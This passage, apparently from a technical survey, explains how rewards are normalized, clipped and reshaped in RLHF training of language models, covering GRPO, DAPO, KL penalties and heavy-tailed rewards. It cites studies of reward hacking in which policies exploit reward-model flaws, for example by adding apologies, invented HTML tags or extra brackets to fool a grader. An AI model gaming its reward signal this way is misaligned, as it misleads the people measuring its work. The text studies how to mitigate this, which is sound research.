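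| Operation | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 0, 1, −1, 0 |
| Subtract the batch average | 0.25, 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.75, −1.25, −0.25 |
| Then divide by the batch standard deviation | 0.45, 0.47, 0.43, 0.45 | −0.45, 1.34, −2.24, −0.45 |
| Subtract each prompt's average | 0, 0.01, −0.01, 0 | 0, 1, −1, 0 |
| Then divide by each prompt's standard deviation | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |

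None of these operations changes the ranking of the answers to a prompt. The gaps on the second prompt are a hundred times as large as those on the first in every row except the last, where they are equal.

### Subtracting one number from every reward

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted its reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them, and a baseline for each prompt cancels the constant anyway. Without such a baseline, centering makes the updates less noisy. If all rewards are near 100, every update makes whatever the policy wrote more likely, and better answers gain on worse ones only because their updates are slightly larger.

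Subtracting the batch average does not remove differences between prompts. In the earlier example, a reward model scores three cooking answers 0, 1 and 2 and three programming answers 100, 101 and 102. The average is 51, so after centering, every cooking answer has a reward of about −50 and every programming answer about +50. The optimizer then lowers the probability of any cooking answer the policy writes, good or bad. These changes cancel over many samples, but they are about fifty times as large as those due to the one-point gaps between answers to the same prompt.

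The zero point also matters when a developer combines the reward model's scores with other rewards. Lambert advises scoring only answers that the policy has finished and giving a fixed penalty to those that hit the length limit. If the penalty is −1 and the reward model's scores run from −6 to −2, an unfinished answer gets a higher reward than any finished one.

### Dividing by one standard deviation for all prompts

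In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalized the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting policy's answers. Lambert calls this kind of transformation whitening and notes that developers apply it to either rewards or advantages to make training more stable.

How much reward scale matters depends on the optimizer. In plain gradient ascent, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying the rewards by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so without a KL penalty, reward scale hardly matters with Adam.

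A sudden change in reward scale during training does matter, because Adam's two running averages adapt at different speeds. If all rewards suddenly become ten times as large and the gradient is otherwise steady, then with Adam's usual settings the average of the gradient catches up within a few dozen updates, while the average of its square takes thousands. After ten updates, the steps are about five times their normal size.

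With a KL penalty, Adam cannot cancel a change in reward scale, because rescaling affects the reward but not the penalty. Dividing the reward by a standard deviation therefore helps developers reuse a KL coefficient across reward models. According to Lambert, early implementations adjusted the coefficient during training to hit a target divergence, which would also compensate for a badly scaled reward. Most current implementations keep the coefficient fixed.

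The coefficient carries over only roughly, because the standard deviation of pooled scores reflects differences between prompts as well as differences between answers to the same prompt. In the 2025 experiments by Razin and colleagues, about 26% of the variance in ArmoRM's scores lay within prompts, compared with 63% for the reward model they trained only on the policy's own answers. After whitening, the typical spread within a prompt is therefore about 1.6 times as large for the second model. Dividing by the average spread within prompts instead would remove this difference.

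As a policy settles on one kind of answer, its rewards become more alike, so a standard deviation recomputed from every batch shrinks. Dividing rewards by it then magnifies the remaining gaps and weakens a fixed KL penalty late in training. Measuring the standard deviation once at the start, as in the 2019 work, avoids this.

Dividing every reward by the same number does not make one prompt's small gaps any larger relative to another prompt's gaps. In the example batch, the first prompt's gaps are a hundredth of the second's both before and after the division. Adam and a higher learning rate have the same limitation because they also rescale all prompts together.

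### Subtracting the prompt's own average

RLOO leaves each answer out of its own baseline, while the simplest group baseline includes it. The resulting advantages differ only by a constant factor. If $\mu$ is the average of all $G$ rewards and $b_i$ is the average without answer $i$, then

$$r_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

With four answers, RLOO's advantages are 4/3 times those in the fourth row of the table. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use this identity to argue that the choice between the two baselines is unimportant, since adjusting the learning rate can offset the factor.

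Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes offsets between prompts but keeps the relative size of all reward gaps, within and across prompts, so the policy still learns most from prompts where the answers' rewards differ most. The best answer to the first prompt still has an advantage of only 0.01.

A single bad score also affects the other answers in its group. Suppose three ordinary answers score 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10. The average is 4, so the advantages are −3, −2, −1 and 6, and the update makes even the best ordinary answer less likely. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this distortion of the group baseline a structural weakness of group-relative methods. In RLOO, the distortion adds noise without biasing the expected update, because each answer's baseline is independent of that answer, so the lasting damage comes from the inflated score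 itself.

### Dividing by the prompt's own standard deviation

GRPO adds one more step. On the first prompt, the deviations from the average are 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0, and their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac14\,(0.01^2+0.01^2)}\approx0.0071.$$

Dividing the deviations by the standard deviation gives 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0 on the first prompt. The second prompt gives the same result because its deviations and standard deviation are both a hundred times as large. Some code, including the software behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), divides the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which gives ±1.22 instead of ±1.41 on both prompts.

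With the first formula, the squared advantages in a group add up to $G$ unless all the rewards are equal, so every prompt whose rewards differ gets advantages of the same overall size. Group normalization can therefore restore the signal on prompts with low reward variance, which neither Adam nor a higher learning rate can do.

The drawback is that the advantages no longer show how much the answers differ. Suppose the reward model's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.007. This error could account for all of the variance in the first prompt's scores, but it accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance in the second's. With the division, the first prompt's errors affect the policy as much as the second prompt's real differences do, whereas without it their effect would be a hundred times smaller.

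Independent errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but systematic errors do not. If a reward model adds 0.01 for a longer answer and typical reward gaps are near 1, the bonus has almost no effect on training without group normalization. With it, the same bonus can produce an advantage as large as a gap of 1 would, on every prompt where the answers otherwise score about the same.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes an outlier more harmful, because the outlier shrinks the gaps between the other scores. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 10 become −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, so neighboring ordinary answers are 0.28 apart. Without the outlier, they would be 1.22 apart.

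Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but the usual $10^{-6}$ does not filter out tiny gaps, so advantages are reliably zero only when the rewards are exactly equal. Rewards that differ from their average by only 0.00001, in the same pattern as in the table, would still get advantages of 1.24 and −1.24.

The reward scale also matters under group normalization when a rule gives some answers a fixed score. Suppose a rule gives an answer without code −0.25, and software tests give three other answers 0, 0 and 1. The answer without code has an advantage of −0.91. Halving the test scores while keeping the penalty at −0.25 changes this advantage to −1.15.

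### How group normalization changes the KL penalty

According to Lambert, standard GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, so the division by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ affects only the reward. The direction of the update for a prompt is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\nabla\bar r(x)-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\Big(\nabla\bar r(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(x)\Big),$$

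where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward. In the units of the original reward, the KL coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(x)$. With $\beta=0.05$, it is 0.035 on the second prompt and only 0.00035 on the first, so the penalty is weakest where the reward model sees the least difference.

The division can change the final policy as well as how fast training reaches it. If two answers start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.01 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimum without the division gives the better answer log odds of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, or a probability of 55%.

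With the division, let $q$ be the probability of the worse answer once it has become small. About $Gq$ of the groups contain exactly one worse answer, and each of these raises the log odds in proportion to $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The average push is therefore $q\sqrt{G-1}$. The penalty pushes back by about $\beta q$ times the log odds, so the two balance at log odds of

$$\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{\beta}.$$

For groups of eight, this is about 53, which is effectively certainty. The formula no longer contains the reward gap, so a gap of 0.0001 would give the same result.

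Many PPO and RLOO implementations instead subtract the penalty from each answer's reward before computing advantages. Applying group normalization after that subtraction would return the balance to 55%, because the two answers have equal penalized rewards at that point.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

When all the rewards in a group are equal, subtracting the average leaves zeros, and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. This happens constantly when a program marks answers right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability

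$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight, the probability of no signal is 0.8% at $p=0.5$, 66% at $p=0.05$ and 92% at $p=0.01$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. The share can also grow as the policy improves. In *PAPO* (2026), the proportion of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B was training.

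*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, uses dynamic sampling: it discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples new prompts until the batch is full. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30, four other changes raised the score to 42, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50. Because the changes were cumulative, the last eight points may partly depend on the earlier ones.

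*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding these groups biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more answers to hard prompts instead. But plain GRPO without a KL penalty has the same bias, because a group with zero advantages contributes nothing to the gradient whether or not it stays in the batch. Refilling the batch with groups that have nonzero advantages makes the gradient less noisy, but doesn't change the relative weight of each kind of problem.

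Dynamic sampling also does not always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement. It increased the compute needed for each training step.

A learned reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, so filtering out groups with zero spread would remove hardly anything. Judges that choose from a few whole-number grades are an exception.

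### The dispute over right-or-wrong rewards

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO should not divide advantages by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. This division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, because their rewards vary least. They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both the per-question division and GRPO's division by answer length.

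Bay and Yearick work out the size of the effect. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\Delta$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the correct answers minus its average over the wrong ones. The prompt contributes $\sigma^2\Delta$ to the first update after sampling without division by $\sigma$, and $\sigma\Delta$ with it.

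| Correct answers out of 8 | Without division ($\sigma^2$) | With division ($\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the division, a group with one correct answer therefore counts 44% as much as an evenly split group, and with the division it counts 66% as much. The division makes the weights more equal, but evenly split groups still count the most.

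For large groups, the division also changes the training objective from the average success rate $p$ over the problems to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Raising one problem's success rate from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, then counts nearly twice as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%. On Big-Math, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would contribute 24.7% of the total gradient with the division, compared with 13.9% without it.

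The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle whether this extra weight does harm. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and found that Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO removes both the length term and the standard deviation term, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the standard deviation. The length term can explain the result by itself, since it reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

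Lambert points out that dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, gives less weight to groups with one correct answer among many wrong ones, which may be where the policy has the most to learn. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead amplifies rare correct answers on hard prompts even more than the division does.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives the most developed defense of dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. How large a step gradient ascent can safely take depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Ge, Liang and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most proportional to its reward variance. Gradient ascent can therefore take larger steps on prompts with low variance, and the division provides them.

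The researchers' theorem gives GRPO a better convergence guarantee than training without division by the standard deviation if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. One of their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with an average of about 0.19. The theorem assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between prompts. The researchers found that the last assumption held approximately at the start of training but not at the end.

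Their experiments do isolate the effect of the division. They compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all, with the same baseline and optimizer (a variant of Adam). With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked best. After 300 updates, its lead over no division was about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the lead later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final differences between the three methods were no larger than the variation between runs. On a harder training set, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation led again, but the test on new problems used a single run.

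Bay and Yearick also found a benefit for hard problems in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with a one-parameter policy. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this difference may come from faster learning, because dividing by a number that never exceeds 0.5 at least doubles the size of every update.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the objective, as its critics argue, but in the best direct comparison it helped or made no difference. It also remains common. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, uses DAPO, including the division, as its default algorithm.

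### When small score differences take over

This defense relies on the rewards being right-or-wrong. If the checker is reliable, a group with low variance contains a few answers that really are better or worse than the rest, so magnifying the difference amplifies real information. With graded rewards, low variance may mean that the answers are about equally good and the scores differ for some minor reason.

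*EFRame* (2025) describes how this can go wrong when developers add a small reward for brevity or formatting to the reward for correctness. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the small reward varies, and the policy learns to write shorter wrong answers. The algebra is simple. Let each answer's reward be $C+\lambda s_i$, where $C$ is the shared reward for correctness, $s_i$ is the side score and $\lambda$ is its weight. Subtracting the average removes $C$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $\lambda$:

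$$\frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the average and standard deviation of the side scores. Making the side reward ten times smaller therefore changes nothing in such a group.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on language models acting as agents. The agents earned 10 points for completing a household task in a text-based simulator, and a side reward of at most 0.1 in total for accurately predicting what they would see next. Training collapsed in all eleven runs that combined a lasting side reward of this kind with ordinary group normalization, including some in a simulated web shop. In the household tasks, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly while their success rate fell to about zero.

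Varying the weight of the side reward between 0.01 and 0.1 made no difference, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of runs without the side reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly. A filter can also miss these groups. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines versions of DAPO that filter on the combined score instead of correctness, so small side rewards can make the scores in an all-wrong group vary enough for the filter to keep it.

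Wang's scores came from fixed rules, so the experiment is indirect evidence about learned reward models. In both cases, normalization turns a tiny spread in scores into full-sized advantages. But Wang's side reward measured something other than success, while small gaps between a reward model's scores may contain some information about quality, depending on how accurate the model is on nearly equal answers.

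There is little direct evidence from learned reward models. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* cites an earlier paper, *Pref-GRPO*, for the observation that normalization can turn minimal gaps between scores into illusory advantages. The GRPO runs by Razin and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the division, because GRPO and RLOO differ in other ways.

Developers can also normalize partially by adding a larger constant to each standard deviation before dividing. With 0.1 instead of $10^{-6}$, the best answers to the two example prompts get advantages of 0.09 and 1.24 instead of 1.41 each. Large gaps are still almost fully normalized, while gaps much smaller than 0.1 stay small. The constant should be roughly as large as the reward model's typical error, so it depends on the reward scale. *STAR-GRPO* instead scores each answer in two ways, uses the pair of scores to estimate how reliable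 the reward is, and shrinks the advantages of groups with unreliable scores. In one of its tests, the policy could exploit a flaw in how the reward model received its text. The method stopped the runaway growth of the flawed reward and improved the reward computed from a corrected version of the text.

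## Capping and reshaping large rewards

Very large rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better answers. Developers can reduce this risk by compressing high rewards before training on them, but this also removes information about which answers are best.

### Why the highest scores are the least trustworthy

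Picking answers by their score also favors answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, error then accounts for half of any score's excess over the mean. That share may be larger for the highest scores, because training can lead the policy to kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed.

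High rewards also affect the policy most, because under a KL penalty the odds of choosing one answer over another grow exponentially with the gap between their rewards. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the policy is therefore pushed toward the worse answer when that answer has the higher reward, so a large mistaken gap does far more damage than a small one.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that errors among the highest rewards are the main cause of overoptimization, where further training on the proxy lowers the ground-truth reward. It compares a reward model that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst. The table applies this comparison to a policy whose answers have ground-truth rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a tenth of the answers in reverse order, and shows the average ground-truth reward at the KL-regularized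 optimum.

| $\beta$ | Worst tenth reversed | Best tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 0.04 | 0.960 | 0.925 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.910 |

Both reward models rank 99% of pairs correctly. Errors among the worst answers do almost no harm, but errors among the best answers make the ground-truth reward fall again once the penalty is weak enough.

Best-of-n can suffer in the same way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes problems where the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

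$$\ln n^\star=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0, this happens at about 3,000 samples when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, and at about 7 when it is 1.5. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores cannot help, because best-of-n uses only their ranking.

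### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

Their proof constructs a policy that copies the starting policy except that it writes answers with rewards above a threshold $t$ more often, with total probability $c/t$. These answers alone contribute at least $c$ to the average reward, however high the threshold. If $q$ is the starting policy's probability of exceeding $t$ and $p=c/t$, the KL divergence is

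$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The table takes $c=10$ and compares a heavy tail, $q=t^{-3}$, with a light one, $q=e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability $p$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.00 | 16.1 |

With the heavy tail, the policy in the last row raises the average reward by about 15 with almost no KL divergence. Only one answer in 10,000 is different, so the average ground-truth reward barely changes if that reward has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

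This result holds whether or not the error is independent of quality, but the reassuring result for light tails requires independence. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the average quality grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with dependent errors. Their reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but makes large, normally distributed errors on average ones. The errors average to zero at every level of quality, yet the answers with extremely high scores are all of average quality.

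The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, so its rewards cannot strictly have a heavy tail. The theorem's practical relevance depends on whether the rewards behave as if they had one over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models. On 16,000 answers written by a Llama model, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. On random tokens, it was unclear whether the tail of its scores was light or heavy. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a model wrote the best sequence they found 1% of the time, this would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer extremes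 may exist. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality is the more common cause of overoptimization, because other researchers have found overoptimization in ordinary reward models.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is instead the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. In the table, it rises as the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, the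 Rényi penalty kept the proxy and ground-truth rewards closer together than the KL penalty did.

### Clipping

A simpler remedy is to bound the reward. If all rewards lie in a range of width $W$, a policy at KL divergence $D$ from the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most $W\sqrt{D/2}$. For $W=1$ and the divergence of 0.0024 in the table, the limit is 0.035.

The limit has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues note that applying a bounded function to the policy's average reward would not help, since a few answers with enormous rewards could still produce the whole increase in that average.

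Clipping lowers every reward above a ceiling to the ceiling, and often raises every reward below a floor to the floor. It keeps the order of answers within the limits but creates ties beyond them, so the policy no longer learns which of two answers above the ceiling is better. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can itself misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one when both fall below the floor.

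### The log-sigmoid of the reward above a reference

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives a smooth alternative from a definition of success. It counts an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The aim is a policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by its probability of being good, raised to a power $1/\beta$ that sets the strength of the change. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies it by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward used in training. The two agree if

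$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, although both are almost certainly good. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01.

The reference must depend on the prompt because Bradley-Terry training leaves a separate arbitrary offset for each prompt, and a curved function treats answers differently depending on that offset. In an ablation, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected in theory for a constant offset. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made results worse. For helpfulness, the researchers used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's rewards on each prompt as the reference. For harmlessness, they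 used the reward of a refusal such as "I can't answer that".

They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using a 220-million-parameter reward model for each goal. Training on the transformed reward gave higher win rates than training on the raw reward at every KL divergence, as measured by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. The policies also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the reward models scored too highly.

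### The sigmoid of the same difference

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and trains on $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averaged over several answers the starting policy wrote to the same prompt. This average is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer to the starting policy's. The table shows how much the training reward rises when the original reward rises by 1.

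| Reward minus reference | Clipped to ±3 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.620 | 0.231 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| 4 to 5 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both keep the ranking of answers to a prompt, and both add almost no reward for further improvements far above the reference. Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid keeps almost the full incentive to improve terrible answers, while the sigmoid flattens out and leaves little.

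Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over UltraFeedback. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares each answer with the starting policy's, and are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored from 0 to 10.

| Training reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 |
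| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed here because the limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's rewards. A fixed ceiling did reduce hacking in a separate test. During a second training pass, the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but held up with the sigmoid.

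These figures describe the policy at the end of a fixed run, so they mainly measure resistance to overtraining. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best policy reached during a run. It mainly helps by keeping the win rate high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

The comparison also partly reflects the reward scale. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it shrinks reward gaps at least fourfold, which makes the fixed KL coefficient of 0.005 at least four times as strong relative to them. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with untransformed rewards also improved the win rate. The log-sigmoid experiments with PaLM 2 avoid this problem because they compare policies at equal KL divergence.

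Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to PPO's critic, a second network that predicts the baseline and learns poorly from very large rewards. They prove that with rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the total the critic must predict is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. At their setting of $\gamma=0.999$, this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A stronger and more direct argument is that a final reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

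Results with other models and algorithms fit the critic explanation. On another dataset, PPO on raw rewards drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, while training with the sigmoid remained stable. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama-3.1-8B's final win rate was about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it, while Qwen3-4B-Base's was 81% with it and 84% without it. GRPO's group normalization may also reduce the sigmoid's effect, because it enlarges the small gaps that the sigmoid leaves between high-scoring answers.

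### Adding several rewards

Transforming one reward preserves its ranking, but transforming several rewards before adding them can change the ranking of the totals. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* gives an example with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness:

| Chance of beating the reference on each | Sum of raw rewards | Sum of log-sigmoids | Sum of sigmoids |
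|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 4.39 | −0.21 | 1.80 |
| 45% and 99% | 4.39 | −0.81 | 1.44 |

The raw sums are equal because an extreme score on one goal makes up for a poor score on the other. Adding log-sigmoids amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so if the two judgments are independent for a given answer, the total is the log of the probability that the answer is good in both respects. With $\beta=1$, training then favors the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

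Adding sigmoids also favors the first answer here, but the sum is the expected number of goals met. An answer with a 1% chance of meeting one goal and a 99% chance of meeting the other would get the same total as an answer with a 50% chance of meeting each, even though the 1% answer almost certainly fails one goal. Adding log-sigmoids would strongly favor the answer with two 50% chances.

The researchers tested sums of log-sigmoids with PPO and with best-of-n for up to 191 samples. Both methods produced more answers that beat the starting policy's median on both goals than they did with the best weighted sum of raw rewards. Applying a log-sigmoid to a single reward doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, so the best-of-n gain must come from how the rewards combine. However, the test favored summing log-sigmoids because it counted an answer as a success only if it met both goals.

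### Widening gaps to speed up training

Research on reward variance implies that the policy's likely answers should get well-separated rewards, and compressing rewards works against this. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between chosen and rejected answers, but say the best way to raise variance is an open question.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* changes the rewards after the reward model has scored a group of answers. It maximizes their variance while keeping them within the original limits, preserving their probability-weighted average and never reversing the order of two answers. The new rewards take at most three values: the upper limit, the lower limit and one value in between. With limits of 0 and 1, for example, four equally likely answers that score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 get new rewards of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The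 variance rises from 0.0125 to 0.2075, but the best two answers are now tied and the gap between the middle two grows from 0.1 to 0.8.

The researchers trained Pythia models with GRPO in groups of eight, using two public reward models and ArmoRM as the ground truth. In four runs for each setup, the adjusted rewards gave a higher average ground-truth reward after the same number of updates. This doesn't show that greater variance caused the improvement, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels any overall increase in spread and leaves only the change in the relative gaps. In the example, the advantages change from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21.

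The runs covered the prompts only once, and the paper leaves robustness to noise and unfamiliar data for future work. Widening reward gaps is most dangerous under those conditions. If the reward model ranks the middle two answers in the wrong order, the adjustment makes that error eight times as large before normalization.

Compressing rewards protects against errors that the policy could exploit, but slows learning where the reward model is right. Widening them has the opposite effects. The sigmoid combines the two because it is steepest near the reference score, where the policy starts, and flattens farther away. Training rewards differ by up to 0.46 when the policy's answers score between −1 and 1 relative to the reference, but by at most 0.04 when they score between 3 and 5. Learning therefore slows as the scores enter the range where Fu and colleagues found them least reliable, and they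 suggest using the resulting plateau as a signal to stop training. The slowdown does the most harm on hard tasks, where the rare answers far above the reference may be the ones the developer wants.

### Penalizing steep gradients instead

Bounding the reward doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics, using a language model's grades from 1 to 5 as the reward. Without any regularization, the policy learned to fool the grader by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

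Ackermann and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and subtract a multiple of the policy gradient's squared length from the training objective. This steers the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the average reward. They assume that similar answers have similar true quality, so a large reward gap between two similar answers must be an error. They prove that a policy in a flat region rarely produces such pairs, and that each such pair adds to the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own answers.

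The proof that flatness makes such pairs rare assumes a policy that chooses a point in continuous space with normally distributed noise, so it does not cover language models. The assumption about similar answers can also fail, since one wrong digit can ruin a mathematical solution. The experiments still support the method. In the run with the language-model judge, the gradient grew larger as hacking began. The table shows the share of test problems solved after training with that judge. It also shows win rates on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, after training with a learned reward model.

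| Task and policy size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
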